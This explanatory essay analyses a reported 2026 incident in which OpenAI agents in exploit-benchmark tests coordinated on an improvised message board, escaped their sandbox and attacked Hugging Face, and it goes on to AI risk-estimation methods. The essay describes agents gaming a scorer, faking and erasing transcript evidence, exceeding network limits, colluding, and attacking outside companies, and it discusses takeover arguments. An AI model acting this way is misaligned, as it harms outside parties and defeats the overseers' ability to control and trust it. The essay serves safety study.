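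OpenAI also let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack. Some agents assigned work to others, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own test because the results could help other agents.

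Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack on the company began, over 90% quickly joined in, although agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The attack should not be counted as 700 separate decisions, because the number probably reflects how fast a plan spreads on a message board more than how often an agent working alone would think of it.

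The first explanation for the attack on Hugging Face was that the agents were trying to steal the answers. Willison (2026) gave it in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* the day after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune (2026) repeated it a week later, and OpenAI still says in its own report that the agents were looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the right codes, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, so the agents could have submitted their codes and passed.

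A threat model that says "agents will steal the answers" leads a company to guard the answers, which would have done little good here.

The evidence about the agents' motives has limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact their report. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had faked, apparently as small trials. The rough counts are probably sound, but the account of motive rests on what the agents wrote while working, which may not fully show what drove them.

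### What earlier writers had described

Reward hacking, which means getting a high score by unintended means, is the oldest and best documented part of the 2026 incidents. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016), published by OpenAI, describes a program that was supposed to win a boat race but instead circled a lagoon hitting the same targets because that earned more points. By 2026 this kind of behavior was common. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more.

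The closest precedent for an AI agent leaving its test environment also came from OpenAI. The system card for its o1 model (September 2024), which reports on the model's safety tests, describes a hacking exercise that a fault had made impossible to complete as intended. The model found a part of the testing system that somebody had left open and got the answer from there. It never reached the internet, and OpenAI considered the behaviour benign. But OpenAI also noted that the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible, a description that fits the July 2026 incident fairly well.

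Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) predicted harm to outsiders. He argued that even a chess-playing robot, if built without special precautions, would try to break into other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He reasoned about goal-seeking systems in general, so a security team could not have learned from the paper which outsiders were at risk, or when.

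The warnings about coordination were less exact. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when one copy of a model has to check another copy's work and might cover for it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) listed collusion between AI systems as a danger, along with groups that have abilities their members lack. Both warnings are much more general than the scenario of a thousand agents on separate tasks finding one another by accident and dividing up the work. Somebody may have described that scenario before 2026, but it doesn't seem to have been a standard one.

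| Part of the incident | Described in print | Did OpenAI's precautions reflect it? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking a higher score by unintended means | Clark and Amodei, 2016; METR, May 2026 | Partly. OpenAI fixed most of the cheats it found, but training rewarded some that it missed | Foreseen and only partly acted on |
| Leaving the test environment | OpenAI's o1 system card, 2024 | Partly. OpenAI blocked direct internet access but relied on a shared service that had a connection outside | Foreseen and only partly acted on |
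| Harm to an outside party | Omohundro, 2008 | Indirectly. OpenAI relied on keeping the agents offline and detected this attack only after it was over | Foreseen in general terms, with too little behind the first defence |
| Coordination among many agents | Collusion in general: Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023; Hammond and colleagues, 2025 | Hardly. The agents shared a service and, until early July, a password | This form perhaps not foreseen, but staff saw it before July |

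### Warnings inside OpenAI

"Nobody foresaw it" is therefore a reasonable excuse for at most the last row, and only until May. That month, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on the shared service. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the service as a message board and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the service in the same way. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

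On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the service offline, and investigators discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI repaired the flaw they had used, stopped giving new tests the shared password and restricted the requests agents could make to the service. It resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way out and set up a new message board.

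OpenAI treated the early July compromise as a familiar kind of event, a break-in through a software flaw, and fixed that flaw competently. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of the message board or its significance at the time. This is Aven's "unknown known" inside a single company, where some people had seen the danger but those who could stop the tests had not. The decision of 27 June also looks like NASA's handling of the O-rings, since an anomaly had so far done no harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

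This looks easier in hindsight than it was, because nobody has published the other alerts that OpenAI's staff presumably handled that summer. Still, the responders in June correctly described agents exchanging messages that they shouldn't have been able to exchange, and then judged that the problem could wait.

OpenAI also had a warning that was easier to act on. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to attack through the intended flaw. After the o1 case, a team might have asked what agents do when they can't succeed honestly, and given them a way to report a broken task without being penalised.

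By the four grades of novelty, the break-in was mostly a new combination of known causes, at a new scale. OpenAI similarly warns that agents can combine weaknesses into routes that people miss when they assess each weakness separately. The invented company's shared notebook has the same flaw.

### Anthropic's breaches and the others

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also attacked other organisations during safety tests. According to Anadolu Agency, the models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests that went back to April. SoylentNews, which reposted a ZDNET article on the subject, treats the two disclosures as similar.

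Those dates make the case nearly useless for judging whether the first disclosure helped anyone prepare. OpenAI went public on 21 July, too late to prevent breaches that began in April. Its disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to look harder or publish sooner, but the nine-day gap doesn't prove that. The more useful lesson is that OpenAI could have learned from the April breaches before July if somebody had noticed and published them sooner.

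Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches. Here too, a breach is evidence about learning only if it began long enough after 21 July for the company to have changed its tests. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* mentions another case, in which a Claude agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source package during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Besides the pauses and new rules that followed, OpenAI changed its own preparation by expanding a system that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI judged the system on an incident it had just spent weeks studying, and nobody yet knows how well it would catch a different one.

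### The case that these were ordinary security failures

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the language of the story almost at once. In posts on 22 July, quoted by Common Dreams, she said that words such as "rogue" lead to groupthink. In her view, people were mistaking a faulty reward function for autonomy, when the AI was working on a task humans had given it, with access they had granted. She added that very few people understand the limits of sandboxes, the closed environments in which engineers run untrusted software. She wrote this a month before the August reports, so she wasn't responding to their accounts of coordination.

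Several security specialists have criticised OpenAI's sandbox. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, points out that OpenAI isolated its agents from one another but gave them all a shared component with network access. He writes that engineers have struggled with sandboxes for over 30 years, and that browser makers now assume theirs will fail, so they limit the damage in advance. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026) reports similar criticism from four other specialists, one of whom described a huge control failure. Dawn Song, whose Berkeley team helped develop the ExploitGym benchmark, told ZDNET that its standard version has its own sandbox and restricts which outside services an agent can reach.

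An essay in the Breakthrough Journal makes the broadest version of the argument. In its account, training had rewarded cheating, and OpenAI then switched off its usual safeguards and gave the agents impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a poorly secured sandbox. The agents used methods that human hackers have used for decades. The essay compares such tests to test flights, in which pilots push a prototype to extremes to learn where it fails. It sees no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment (AI acting against its makers' or users' intentions) in released products with reasonable safeguards. Its two writers say they have no special expertise in AI. They have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from exaggerated ones, and they expect new risks to resemble old ones more than people admit.

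The best evidence for this side comes from OpenAI. After the incident, it measured how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the ChatGPT product. If the result holds, ordinary precautions can greatly reduce such attacks, but it is preliminary and nobody outside OpenAI appears to have repeated it.

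Some versions of this argument go too far. Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), relaying an article from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, says that engineers watched the model exploit the weakness and chose to let it continue. Staff did let a run continue in June, but the break-in came from later runs, and OpenAI detected it only afterwards. The Townhall piece also says that the 1,200 agents were one model run 1,200 times. In fact two models took part, and copies of a single model could still do harm if they can organise themselves.

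### The case that they were early forms of something new

In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto, which he and Wiblin published as text. He said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the decisions and people could no longer stop them. Christiano helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks for himself.

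As the host, Rob Wiblin, summarises the argument, today's training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. AI will also soon speed up AI research, so much more capable systems with the same tendency could arrive within a year or two. In Wiblin's summary, the break-in followed almost the same path as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

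In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's “dangerous moment”*, Christiano describes the harms so far as very small in scale, but says that much more capable systems acting in the same way might cause irreversible harm.

The investigation gives him more support than the July accounts did. Within hours, dozens of agents were pooling their findings, and Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone. Agents that had cheated to find the answer looked for ways to erase the evidence. A faulty reward function may explain why they wanted to cheat, but not how well they organised.

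But the two missing steps are the ones that would make it a takeover. Wijk and colleagues found that whenever agents gave a reason for tampering with transcripts, the reason was to fool the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. Christiano also says that there is no reference class for a takeover. He puts the risk at about 50% if developers build as fast as they can, but says that this is his opinion.

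Christiano's fears aren't new. He gave a talk called *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* in February 2023, and Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that except for the timing, Christiano's picture is close to one he might have given in 2016. A takeover would be unprecedented, but people have already imagined it in some detail. Safety teams have therefore been warned about it, however likely they think it is.

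The two sides disagree less about the July break-in than their language suggests. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus accepted most of the sceptical case within days, because the agents were following instructions with their guardrails off. He still expected more such incidents. Known precautions would probably have stopped this break-in, but the two sides still dispute whether they will stop a similar attempt by much more capable agents.

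### Evidence that would separate the two views

An independent group could repeat the ExploitGym runs on each new generation of models, using a properly sealed copy of the internet and the recommended precautions. If the incidents were ordinary security failures, the rate of attacks should stay low as models improve, whereas if Christiano is right, it should start to rise even though the precautions stay the same.

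The number of agents matters in such a test. As a crude estimate, a hundredfold reduction would leave seven of the 700 attackers. A single agent started the main message board, so that could be enough. But most of the 700 joined something already under way, and it might never have started with so few willing participants.

A second experiment would penalise cheating in training and then search for it with methods that the training never used. If the penalties repair the reward function, both visible and hidden cheating should fall. On Christiano's account, some of the cheating will instead move out of sight. OpenAI has published one hint, from a training run for the model that led the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, while the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't, rose sharply. That happened before OpenAI tried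 to correct the behaviour, so it doesn't show whether penalties hide cheating.

Researchers could also test for the first missing step by making agents get past a simulated human reviewer, instead of an automated scorer, to earn a high score. If agents deceive the reviewer just as readily, the distinction between deceiving a scorer and deceiving a person will no longer be a reason to find July's events reassuring. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, because they had agreed with OpenAI to leave that question out.

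Ordinary use will provide evidence too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. A serious break-in by a released agent with its safeguards on would greatly weaken the Breakthrough Journal's case, while several years of heavy use without one would strengthen it. Christiano thinks developers may not have several years, which is a good reason to run the experiments first.

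## Estimating the probability of an event that has never happened

Christiano's 50% estimate isn't based on a count of past takeovers, because there have been none. Safety teams face a smaller version of this problem when they fill in a risk model. If an agent has never wiped the company's backups, the observed rate is zero, but that doesn't mean the chance is zero. The team still has to estimate whether it is closer to one in ten or one in a million.

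Analysts can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened using evidence such as how many chances it has had to happen, how often it has nearly happened, or how likely each step towards it is. These methods all depend on assumptions that tend not to hold for AI systems.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the company has released 50 versions of its agent and none has wiped a backup. If the chance per release were *p*, and the releases were independent, the chance of *n* clean releases in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how large *p* could be before such a clean record became surprising, and they usually take "surprising" to mean a chance of 5%:

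$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an event has not happened in any of n releases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability per release is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 50 releases, the limit is about 6%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

A rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century gives a single best estimate instead of a limit. He started by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After *n* trials without the event, the chance that it happens on the next trial is then 1/(*n* + 2), or about 1.9% after 50 releases. The rule's weakness is that it gives 50% before any trials, which is implausible for most disasters. A common alternative puts more weight on values of *p* near 0 and 1, and gives about 1% after 50 releases.

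The company could also count each run of the agent as a trial:

| Trial | Trials without the event | Upper limit (3/*n*) | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One release | 50 | 6% per release | 1.9% per release |
| One run of the agent | 1,000,000 | 0.0003% per run | 0.0001% per run |

Both rows can describe the same history, although the second looks far more reassuring. If each release made 20,000 runs, a limit of 0.0003% per run equals about 6% per release. At ten million runs a year, the per-run limit would still allow 30 wiped backups a year.

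The choice of trial starts to matter when the future differs from the past. Suppose the next release will make 200,000 runs. If the danger arises afresh in every run, like a typing mistake, the upper limit for that release rises to about 45%. If it comes from a flaw that a release either has or lacks, and that shows up early, the extra runs hardly matter and the limit stays near 6%. The million clean runs then count as only 50 observations. The team can't tell from the arithmetic which of these is true, so somebody has to know how the agent could come to wipe a backup.

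The trials are also usually not independent, as the spread of the Hugging Face attack among OpenAI's agents showed. Attackers also learn. Touzet and colleagues give the example of someone who uses the failure of 100 phishing messages to design the 101st. The rule of three would put that message's chance of success at no more than 3%, but the rule applies only if the message is just like the others.

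The estimate also depends on whether anyone would have noticed the event. When a study reports that a drug had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Missing data as data* similarly argues that a city where 99% of people report having had no burglaries is probably safer than one where only 10% of people reply. If the company's monitoring would catch a fraction *d* of events, the limit becomes roughly 3/(*nd*), so monitoring that catches half of them raises the limit from 6% to 12%.

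The rule can also make a rare event look common. If the trials had only 300 patients, the rule gives an upper limit of 1% for a side effect that occurs in one patient in 100,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns about this because regulatory guidance uses the rule to assign frequencies to side effects that doctors report only after a drug goes on sale.

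For AI, the most serious problem is probably that old trials can become irrelevant when an agent gets a new permission. If the company gave its agent access to the backups only six releases ago, the first 44 releases provide no evidence about whether it will wipe them. The approximation 3/*n* is poor for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 39%.

### How often something new turns up

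To use either rule, the team must first name the event. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good found a way around this while breaking German codes during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a type nobody has seen yet:

$$P(\text{new type}) \approx \frac{\text{types seen exactly once}}{\text{all observations}}$$

Suppose a company sorts 200 incident reports by type. If 30 types appear only once, the chance that the next report is of a new type is about 30/200, or 15%.

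This works because if we remove one report from the pile, its type will be missing from the other 199 only if that report was the sole example of its type. This is true of 30 of the 200 reports. The next report is in much the same position as a removed one, so the chance that it is of a new type should be about 30 in 200.

This improves on the "anything else" line in a list of hazards because the team has an estimate of how often incidents will fall outside its list, even though it still can't describe them. People consistently assign too little probability to "all other problems", as in the experiments with the car that won't start, so an estimate based on data could be a useful correction. But the estimate doesn't measure how much harm a new type of incident will do.

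The number also depends on how finely an analyst sorts the reports. An analyst who files leaks by email, by calendar and through published code as three types will find more types that occur only once than an analyst who files them all as "leaks". The reports also have to be roughly random draws, and the AI Incident Database's entries on Kosovo, for example, were not.

Good and Turing's estimate assumes that the next report comes from the same process that produced the first 200, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. If the company gives its agents a shared notebook next month, some types of incident that were previously impossible could occur. The 30 single reports don't account for these new types, so the 15% will probably be too low. The estimate can also be too high if the company removes a permission that caused many odd incidents.

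A team can check whether the source of its reports has changed by comparing its estimate with new reports. If it estimates a 15% chance that a report will show a new type, it should expect about three new types in the next 20 reports. If it finds eight, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, the source has very likely changed, and the team should stop relying on estimates from the older reports.

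### Near misses as data

Nuclear engineers also have few disasters to learn from, so they rely partly on studying near misses. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a programme that looks for precursors, meaning events at power plants that could have led to reactor core damage. For each event, analysts use a risk model of the plant to calculate the probability of core damage given the failures that occurred. An event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

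In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the cooling water. Nobody was hurt and no radiation escaped, so the event would not appear in a record of accidents. The NRC calculated that the plant's condition had raised the chance of core damage by about 6 in 1,000.

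If *qᵢ* is the chance that near miss *i* would have become a disaster, and *T* is the time the record covers, a rough estimate of the yearly rate is

$$\text{rate} \approx \frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_k}{T}$$

Suppose the company's mail filter stopped 40 messages containing customer files over two years, and tests show the filter misses 2% of such messages. The agent also once saved a file with the published code, where an engineer spotted it by chance within the hour. The team judges there was a 50% chance that an outsider would have found it first. The expected number of leaks over the two years is therefore 40 × 0.02 + 0.5 = 1.3, or about 0.65 a year. The company should expect a leak roughly every 18 months, even though it has never had one.

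NASA could have applied precursor analysis to the shuttle's record, counting each flight that returned with damaged O-rings or missing foam as a partial disaster and adding it to the total. OpenAI could have treated the alert of 27 June the same way. To estimate *q*, someone would have had to say what was still preventing the agents from attacking an outside company.

But *q* comes from a risk model, so it can't be calculated for a near miss on a route that the model omits. Someone also has to recognise the event as a near miss and record it. And AI companies have nothing like the standard plant models that the NRC uses to compare an event in Ohio with one in Alabama.

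### Multiplying the steps

When there are too few near misses to count, analysts can break the event into steps and estimate each one. The chance of the whole chain is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(S_1)\,P(S_2 \mid S_1)\,P(S_3 \mid S_1, S_2)\cdots$$

The team might estimate the chance that a hidden instruction makes the agent mail out a customer file this year by multiplying the chances of each step. It might put the chance that the agent obeys such an instruction at 20%, that it then opens a customer file at 50%, that it mails the file at 60% and that the mail filter fails at 10%. Multiplying these gives 0.6%.

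It is easy to forget that the formula uses the filter's failure rate given that an attacker has taken over the agent, not its average failure rate. The filter may miss 10% of ordinary mistakes, but an attacker clever enough to take over the agent may also tell it to paste the file's contents into the message, where the filter doesn't look. Against that attacker, the filter might fail 90% of the time, which raises the answer from 0.6% to 5.4%. Using the average rate would then underestimate the risk by a factor of nine, even if every number came from real data.

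Leaving out a route has a similar effect. The agent can also leak the file by saving it with the published code. If it has a 5% chance of doing this once it has opened the file, this route adds another 0.5%, so an estimate without it misses nearly half of the risk.

The team isn't sure about any of these numbers, so it can give each a range and combine them with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each step from its range, multiplies the values and records the result. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, then sorts the results to show how widely they vary.

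Suppose a team's best guess for the probability of each step in a four-step chain is 10%, and the team is 90% sure that each true value is within a factor of three of that, between about 3% and 30%. Multiplying the best guesses gives 0.01%. If the errors are independent and symmetric around the best guess on a logarithmic scale, 90% of simulated results fall between about 0.001% and 0.09%. Their average is 0.024%, more than twice the product of the best guesses, because a few high draws raise it.

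The range is narrower if the errors in the four guesses are independent, because an overestimate at one step tends to offset an underestimate at another. If all four guesses come from someone who underrates what agents can do, they will all be too low. In the extreme case, where the errors are perfectly correlated, the range runs from about one in a million to nearly one in a hundred.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, says that most current AI risk models assume the quantities in them are independent, and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Modelling these links properly takes a lot of work, because the number of pairs to consider rises from ten in a risk model with five quantities to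 45 in one with ten.

Splitting an event into finer steps makes each question easier to answer, but small errors compound. If each of ten steps has a true chance of 95%, the whole chain succeeds 60% of the time, but an analyst who estimates 90% for each step will get 35%. Fine splitting can also leave out some of the ways the event could happen. An expert who estimates the chance that a spy agency breaks into a network can draw on a general sense of how often such agencies succeed, by whatever means. If the analyst divides the break-in into particular steps, the estimate excludes any method that nobody listed.

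### SaferAI's method

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) may be the most developed attempt to apply these tools to AI. The team works mostly at SaferAI, which also produced the paper by Touzet and colleagues. They first estimate the harm that would occur without AI, then how much AI changes it. They have tested this mainly on cybercrime, where police, insurers and security firms have collected figures for years.

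They start with combinations of attacker, target and method. Their own categories give 560 combinations, and they keep a small set based on history and plausibility. For each one, they estimate how many groups carry out such attacks, how often each group tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. The invented figures below show how the comparison works.

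| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 130 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $4 million | $15.6 million |

The expected damage almost quadruples, although none of the four factors doubles. A company that tested only whether its model made attacks more likely to succeed would miss most of this increase.

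The second column is harder to fill in than the first. Murray and colleagues use scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, as indirect evidence. They ask experts to suppose that a particular task is the hardest one an AI model can reliably do, then estimate how likely a criminal group using that model would be to complete a given step of the attack. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty links benchmark scores to probabilities. A simulation then combines the answers, taking all its numbers from one expert at a time so that an optimist's estimates stay together. This avoids some of the false confidence that comes from treating errors in different estimates as independent.

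Murray and colleagues' work is careful and frank about its limits. For simplicity, they set the chance of success by any route outside the model to zero. They assume that the number of attackers doesn't rise when attacks become more likely to succeed, although they expect it would. Their ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack, so the ranges probably understate the total where a few attacks cause most of the damage. Their selection also favours kinds of attack that have already happened. They defend this for forecasts of the next 12 months because they expect wholly new kinds to be a small part of the risk in that period. That defence is fair for cybercrime in general, but a forecast in June 2026 that excluded new kinds of attack would have missed the one on Hugging Face.

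To check their review process, the researchers changed three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, rewrote the reasons given for them to match, and sent the scenario to a cybersecurity expert. They had warned him that it might contain false values.

| Step in the attack | Original best guess | Altered best guess | What the expert thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the attacker's code | 50% | 85% | A little high; perhaps 60% |
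| Gaining an administrator's powers | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the victim's files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

The expert objected to all three altered steps, and Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cybercrime. They tested it honestly and published more than most risk modellers have, but the result is weak evidence. Only one expert took part, he knew to look for errors, and he called a change from 70% to 90% only "a little high". The published log includes only his comments on the altered steps, so readers can't see how he reacted to the genuine ones. The test also couldn't show that the original numbers were right, only that this expert's beliefs were closer to them than to the altered ones.

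The method has a deeper problem with loss of control, where AI systems act against people's wishes and people can't stop them. Murray and colleagues note that such scenarios have no baseline. Break-ins from before criminals had AI can serve as a baseline for AI-assisted crime, but there could be no attacks by AI agents before agents existed. The first column of the table is therefore empty, and the estimate loses the part that was based on records. Records may still exist for some steps in a chain. For instance, security firms know how often a stolen password opens a server, regardless of who stole it. But there are no such records for the most important steps, such as whether an agent will try to steal a password, and benchmark scores can't replace them.

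Murray and colleagues still think the method can extend to loss of control, because these cases also have an actor, a series of steps and measurable harm. But they also warn that if an AI model hides its abilities during tests, every estimate that relies on benchmark scores will be too low, and the probability of this could matter more than any other number in the risk model.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

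A team that does all this well may arrive at a very small number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, which the *Journal of Risk Research* published in 2010, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. A calculation gives the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the overall chance is

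$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. Then

$$P(X) = 0.000001 \times 0.999 + 0.01 \times 0.001 \approx 0.000011$$

The total probability is 11 in a million, of which 10 in a million comes from the possibility of a flaw. Making the original calculation ten times more precise would barely change the total.

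A 0.1% chance of a flaw is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers never warrant retraction. They also cite studies in which hospital staff miscalculated roughly 1 to 2% of drug doses, even though lives depended on getting them right.

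Errors can enter an estimate through the theory, the model or the calculation. In 1954, American scientists at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. They understood the physics and knew how much was at stake, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

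Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the chance of a particular disaster below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, more than a million times the estimate. The argument did have a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although no one could have observed anything else. The collider had been running for five years by the time other researchers noticed and corrected this.

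The chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that people have very little idea what this chance is for the Large Hadron Collider, so they work backwards from an acceptable level of risk. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15% for the risk to be acceptable. They consider it too bold to assume the chance is that low without further argument.

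Physicists could reasonably reply that a flawed safety argument doesn't make a collider dangerous, since its conclusion can still be true. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests a one-in-10 or one-in-100 chance that the collider's safety assessment is in error, and says that this chance accounts for most of the upper bound on the risk. The bound assumes the worst case, in which every error leads to disaster, so the actual risk may be lower.

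AI agents differ from colliders because people have repeatedly seen agents leave their test environments, whereas nobody has seen a planet turn into strange matter. Once OpenAI's agents were online, the harm required only that they be good at hacking and have a reason to try, not any new physics. In a case like this, a safety team should probably put the risk of harm, given a flaw, well above 1%, which makes a claim of "one in a million" very hard to sustain.

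The formula raises a tiny estimate because almost any other value is higher, and it would lower an estimate of 99% for the same reason. Using it doesn't rule out every action that carries an imaginable risk. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that dropping a pencil might somehow end the world, and answer that, with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

A second, independent argument for safety reduces the problem. If each argument has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total in the example above falls back to about one in a million. But two arguments aren't independent if they rely on the same benchmark scores or come from the same team. A company therefore needs a second reason for safety that would still hold if the first were flawed, such as a backup that the agent can't reach.

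### Do such numbers claim too much?

Critics say that figures such as "11 in a million" suggest a precision that nobody has. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, which discusses the estimates in Ord's book *The Precipice*, suggests that even after a great deal of research, it may be appropriate to remain uncertain about a risk's order of magnitude. The uncertainty can also be lopsided, since if someone puts a risk at one in ten, the true probability could be a hundred times lower but not a hundred times higher. Touzet and colleagues, who favour putting numbers on AI risks, warn that people give too much weight to figures that look exact.

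The usual reply is that a decision implies a probability even when nobody states one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when people can't avoid a choice, doing nothing is one of the options, so they have to work with rough and disputed probabilities. Suppose a separate backup system costs $50,000 a year and would prevent a loss of $10 million. On expected cost alone, it is worth buying if the yearly chance of the loss is above 0.5%. A manager who declines to estimate the chance and doesn't buy the system has acted as though it were below 0.5%.

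This reply is right, but the manager's decision implies only that the chance is below a certain level, and the decision may have been about the budget. The example also shows how little precision most decisions need. If the team's range is 2 to 20%, the company should buy the system, and there is no need to argue about whether the chance is 6% or 9%. If the range is 0.001 to 1%, it includes values above and below 0.5%, and the team should report that the estimate doesn't settle the matter. The company might then look for a cheaper precaution or pay for the test that would narrow the range most.

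So teams should publish each range with the decision it is meant to inform. Wisakanto and colleagues partly do this by sorting risks into bands that cover whole orders of magnitude. The objection is stronger when a number leaves the team that made it, because a regulator who sees "0.6%" in a table can't tell that the filter's failure rate was a guess.

### Checking a risk model without a catastrophe

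AI risk modellers can't compare their predictions of catastrophes with past records, as engineers who model floods can. Jackson and colleagues write that nobody can show a risk model is valid without testing it against outcomes, but those outcomes are the ones the model is meant to prevent. Malcolm Murray also helped write their report, so the criticism comes partly from within the field.

Data on near misses and lesser events is still too patchy to make up for the lack of past cases. Sources disagree so widely about the damage from cyberattacks that a risk model could match one and contradict another. As criminals come to use AI for everything, researchers will also lose the baseline of what criminals achieve without it, and will be able to measure it only by recruiting people for experiments.

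The workshop's participants suggested checking whether a model is at least stable. If its answer swings from 1% to 40% when one poorly known input moves within its plausible range, anyone who quotes the answer should also state that input. If the answer hardly moves, an error in the input matters less. This check is useful, but a stable model can still be wrong. Several models can also agree and be wrong, especially if their builders share assumptions. Some teams use language models as substitute experts, and Jackson and colleagues see a circularity in asking such models to estimate the dangers of systems like themselves.

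The workshop report also suggests that many current methods may produce something closer to a lower limit than a best estimate, because any selection of scenarios covers only part of what could happen. A lower limit can show that one safeguard removes more of the known risk than another, but a regulator deciding on a release needs to know whether the total risk is below a threshold, which a lower limit can't show.

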